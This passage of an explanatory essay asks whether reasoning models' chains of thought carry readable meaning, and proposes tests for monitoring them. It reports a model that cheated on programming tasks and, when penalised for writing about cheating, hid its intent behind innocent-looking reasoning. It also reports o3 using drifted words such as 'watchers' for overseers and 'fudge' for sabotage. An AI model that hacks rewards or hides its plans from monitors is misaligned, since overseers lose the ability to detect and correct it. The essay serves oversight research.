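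Kambhampati and colleagues also object to treating the length of a chain of thought as a measure of effort. They took a model trained on complicated mazes and gave it 100 grids with no walls in the way. It solved five, and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. A long chain of thought can be a sign that a problem is unfamiliar to the model, even if it is easy.

Finally, they claim that no theory connects the meaning of the text to the solution. They have a point, because the theory of serial computation would hold just as well if the model wrote in a private code.

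They claim only that the text doesn't have to have a meaning people can understand, not that it never can. This is a strong argument for testing whether it does, but a weak one for their further recommendation that researchers stop looking for such meaning. If some chains of thought mean what they appear to and others don't, it is worth knowing which.

They also make an exception for requests to outside tools. When a model sends "17 × 45" to a calculator, the calculator multiplies 17 by 45. A model that privately used "17" to mean 71 would get back a number it couldn't use, unless its code happened to preserve multiplication.

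### Whether larger models reason as people do

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in mathematics. When Quanta Magazine asked whether the model had used any outside help, such as a proof checker, Bubeck said "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI had released a summary that two human experts rewrote with the help of another model. The summary lets readers judge the mathematics but not whether the model's own words meant what they seemed to. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought.

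Kambhampati told the magazine that he thinks of the text as mumbling. Someone trying to remember something may mutter related words until it comes back, and the exact words hardly matter. He suggests that the text similarly helps a model retrieve something close to the answer from its training. He doubts that a model would describe its steps before giving the solution, because that seems harder than guessing the solution.

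He may be right about questions that mostly need recall. The reverse is true of long calculations, where each step is easy but guessing the result in a single pass may be impossible. MAKER's million moves in the Tower of Hanoi are also hard to explain as mumbling, because every move depended on an accurate written description of the disks.

Monitoring gives some evidence from less formal text. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues of a leading reasoning model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. Monitors that saw only the model's code caught about 60% of its most common kinds of cheating, while those that also read its chain of thought caught 95%. The model would write things like "let's hack" and then do so. A reader who took these words in their ordinary sense could predict what the model would do next, which would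 be unlikely if that sense were unrelated to the model's behavior. This doesn't prove that the words caused the cheating.

### How the wording drifts

Some of the text is less clear. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published reasoning by OpenAI's o3 that included the phrase "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* collects other odd usages that recur in o3's text. "Watchers" apparently means the people overseeing the model, "fudge" means sabotage, and "cunning" means getting around a restriction. "Overshadows" and "illusions" seem to change meaning from place to place.

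Usages like these are harder to spot than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese. "Watchers" is an ordinary English word that the model seems to use in a special sense. A reader who knows only the usual sense could misunderstand the sentence without noticing.

A simple version of the reinforcement learning that produces these models shows why the wording can drift. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and after each one training changes the weights $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

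$$A \sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t}).$$

The sum runs over every token $w_t$ in the attempt. The term for each token is the change in the weights that would make that token more likely after the tokens before it, $w_{<t}$. The multiplier $A$ is the score of the attempt's answer minus the average score. Because $A$ is the same for every token, words that led to the answer get the same credit as words that did not contribute to it.

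Suppose a model makes eight attempts and gets four right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.5, so $A$ is 0.5 for the right attempts and −0.5 for the wrong ones. If "watchers" appears in three of the right attempts and one of the wrong ones, training will tend to make the word more common, even if it did not affect the result. Over many problems these chance associations mostly cancel out. When they don't, the reward does not restore the original wording.

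Some of the drift may also be useful to the model. Developers often want shorter reasoning, which favours abbreviations, and a model may need to refer often to things English has no short word for. *On Thinkish* compares this with the history of English, in which "silly" once meant "blessed", then "innocent", then "pitiable", then "foolish". That change took about a thousand years, partly because speakers had to go on understanding one another, whereas a model's chain of thought doesn't need a human listener.

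The model itself must understand the words it reasons in, so pretraining limits how far their meanings can drift from ordinary usage. The model uses the same weights to write a word and to read it. It can easily start to use "watchers" for overseers, because the two words already appear in similar places in human writing. Using "blue" for red would conflict with nearly everything it had learned about both words. Until its writing and reading changed together, the new usage would produce wrong answers, and training would discourage it. Drift should therefore happen most easily in small steps between related meanings. Many developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which slows any change.

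The small maze models had no human language to keep their traces from drifting. Valmeekam and colleagues gave them further training that rewarded them only for correct paths. The model trained on correct traces with scattered walls improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Much of that fall came from "close" lines for cells that weren't on the list at the time. Perhaps the model had learned to leave out some of the "create" lines, which would be more an abbreviation than a new language. The corridor model also improved, from 79.9% to 89.6%, but its traces stayed about 98% valid. So the text can drift when only the answer is rewarded, but it doesn't always.

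Developers can make a model's reasoning easier to read. *On Thinkish* reports that GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each produced more readable reasoning than the model before, and cites this as a sign that OpenAI corrected the problem on purpose. It isn't clear whether making reasoning more readable reduces accuracy. Kambhampati and colleagues write that DeepSeek's model became less accurate when its developers retrained it on English reasoning, but DeepSeek changed several things at once, so English may not have been the cause.

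Readable text may also not mean what it appears to mean. When Baker and colleagues penalised their model for writing about cheating, it learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went on cheating. A developer who rewards a chain of thought for sounding clear could get the same result, whereas odd wording at least lets a reader notice that something has changed.

### Testing for shared meaning

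Readers can reasonably assume shared meaning when something other than the model acts on the text and gets the right result, as with tool calls, program code and exact notation such as the positions of disks. They can also start from that assumption when a pretrained model with little further training writes ordinary working for an ordinary problem. The assumption is much less safe, and needs testing, after long training that rewarded only answers, when familiar words appear in odd places, or when right answers keep following steps that don't support them.

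The three cups are enough to show how. Researchers could give a model the line "green, red, blue", say that someone now swaps the middle and right cups, and ask where the red cup is. They would leave out the original arrangement, so that the model couldn't work out the answer from the beginning. The right answer is "on the right". They could then make three changes:

| Change | If the words have their usual meaning | If the model uses a private code |
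|---|---|---|
| Reword the line: "Red is between green on the left and blue on the right" | It still answers "right" | It may fail, because the new wording isn't in the code |
| Alter the meaning: "red, green, blue" | It answers "left" | It may give an answer that a reader wouldn't predict |
| Give the original line to an unrelated model | The other model answers "right" | The other model may misread the line |

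Lanham and colleagues used the rewording test. Rewording alone can't distinguish a model that shares our meanings from one that ignores the text, so it needs to be paired with the second test. In that test, the answer has to change to the one that follows from the new line, because any other change may only mean that an unexpected word disrupted the model.

The third test also works for prose, where it is hard to alter one fact without changing anything else. Researchers can look for drift by giving a model's text to an earlier version of the same model. Anwar and colleagues did something close to this when they had their original coding model write programs from the retrained model's reasoning. If the earlier version can use the text as well as the later one, the later version probably hasn't developed a private code since then. But both versions could share a habit that predates them, so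 an unrelated model is a better choice.

A model may pass all three tests with "red" and fail them with "watchers". So a developer who relies on a monitor to catch plans to deceive people needs to test the words the model uses for people and for deception, and retest them after each round of training.
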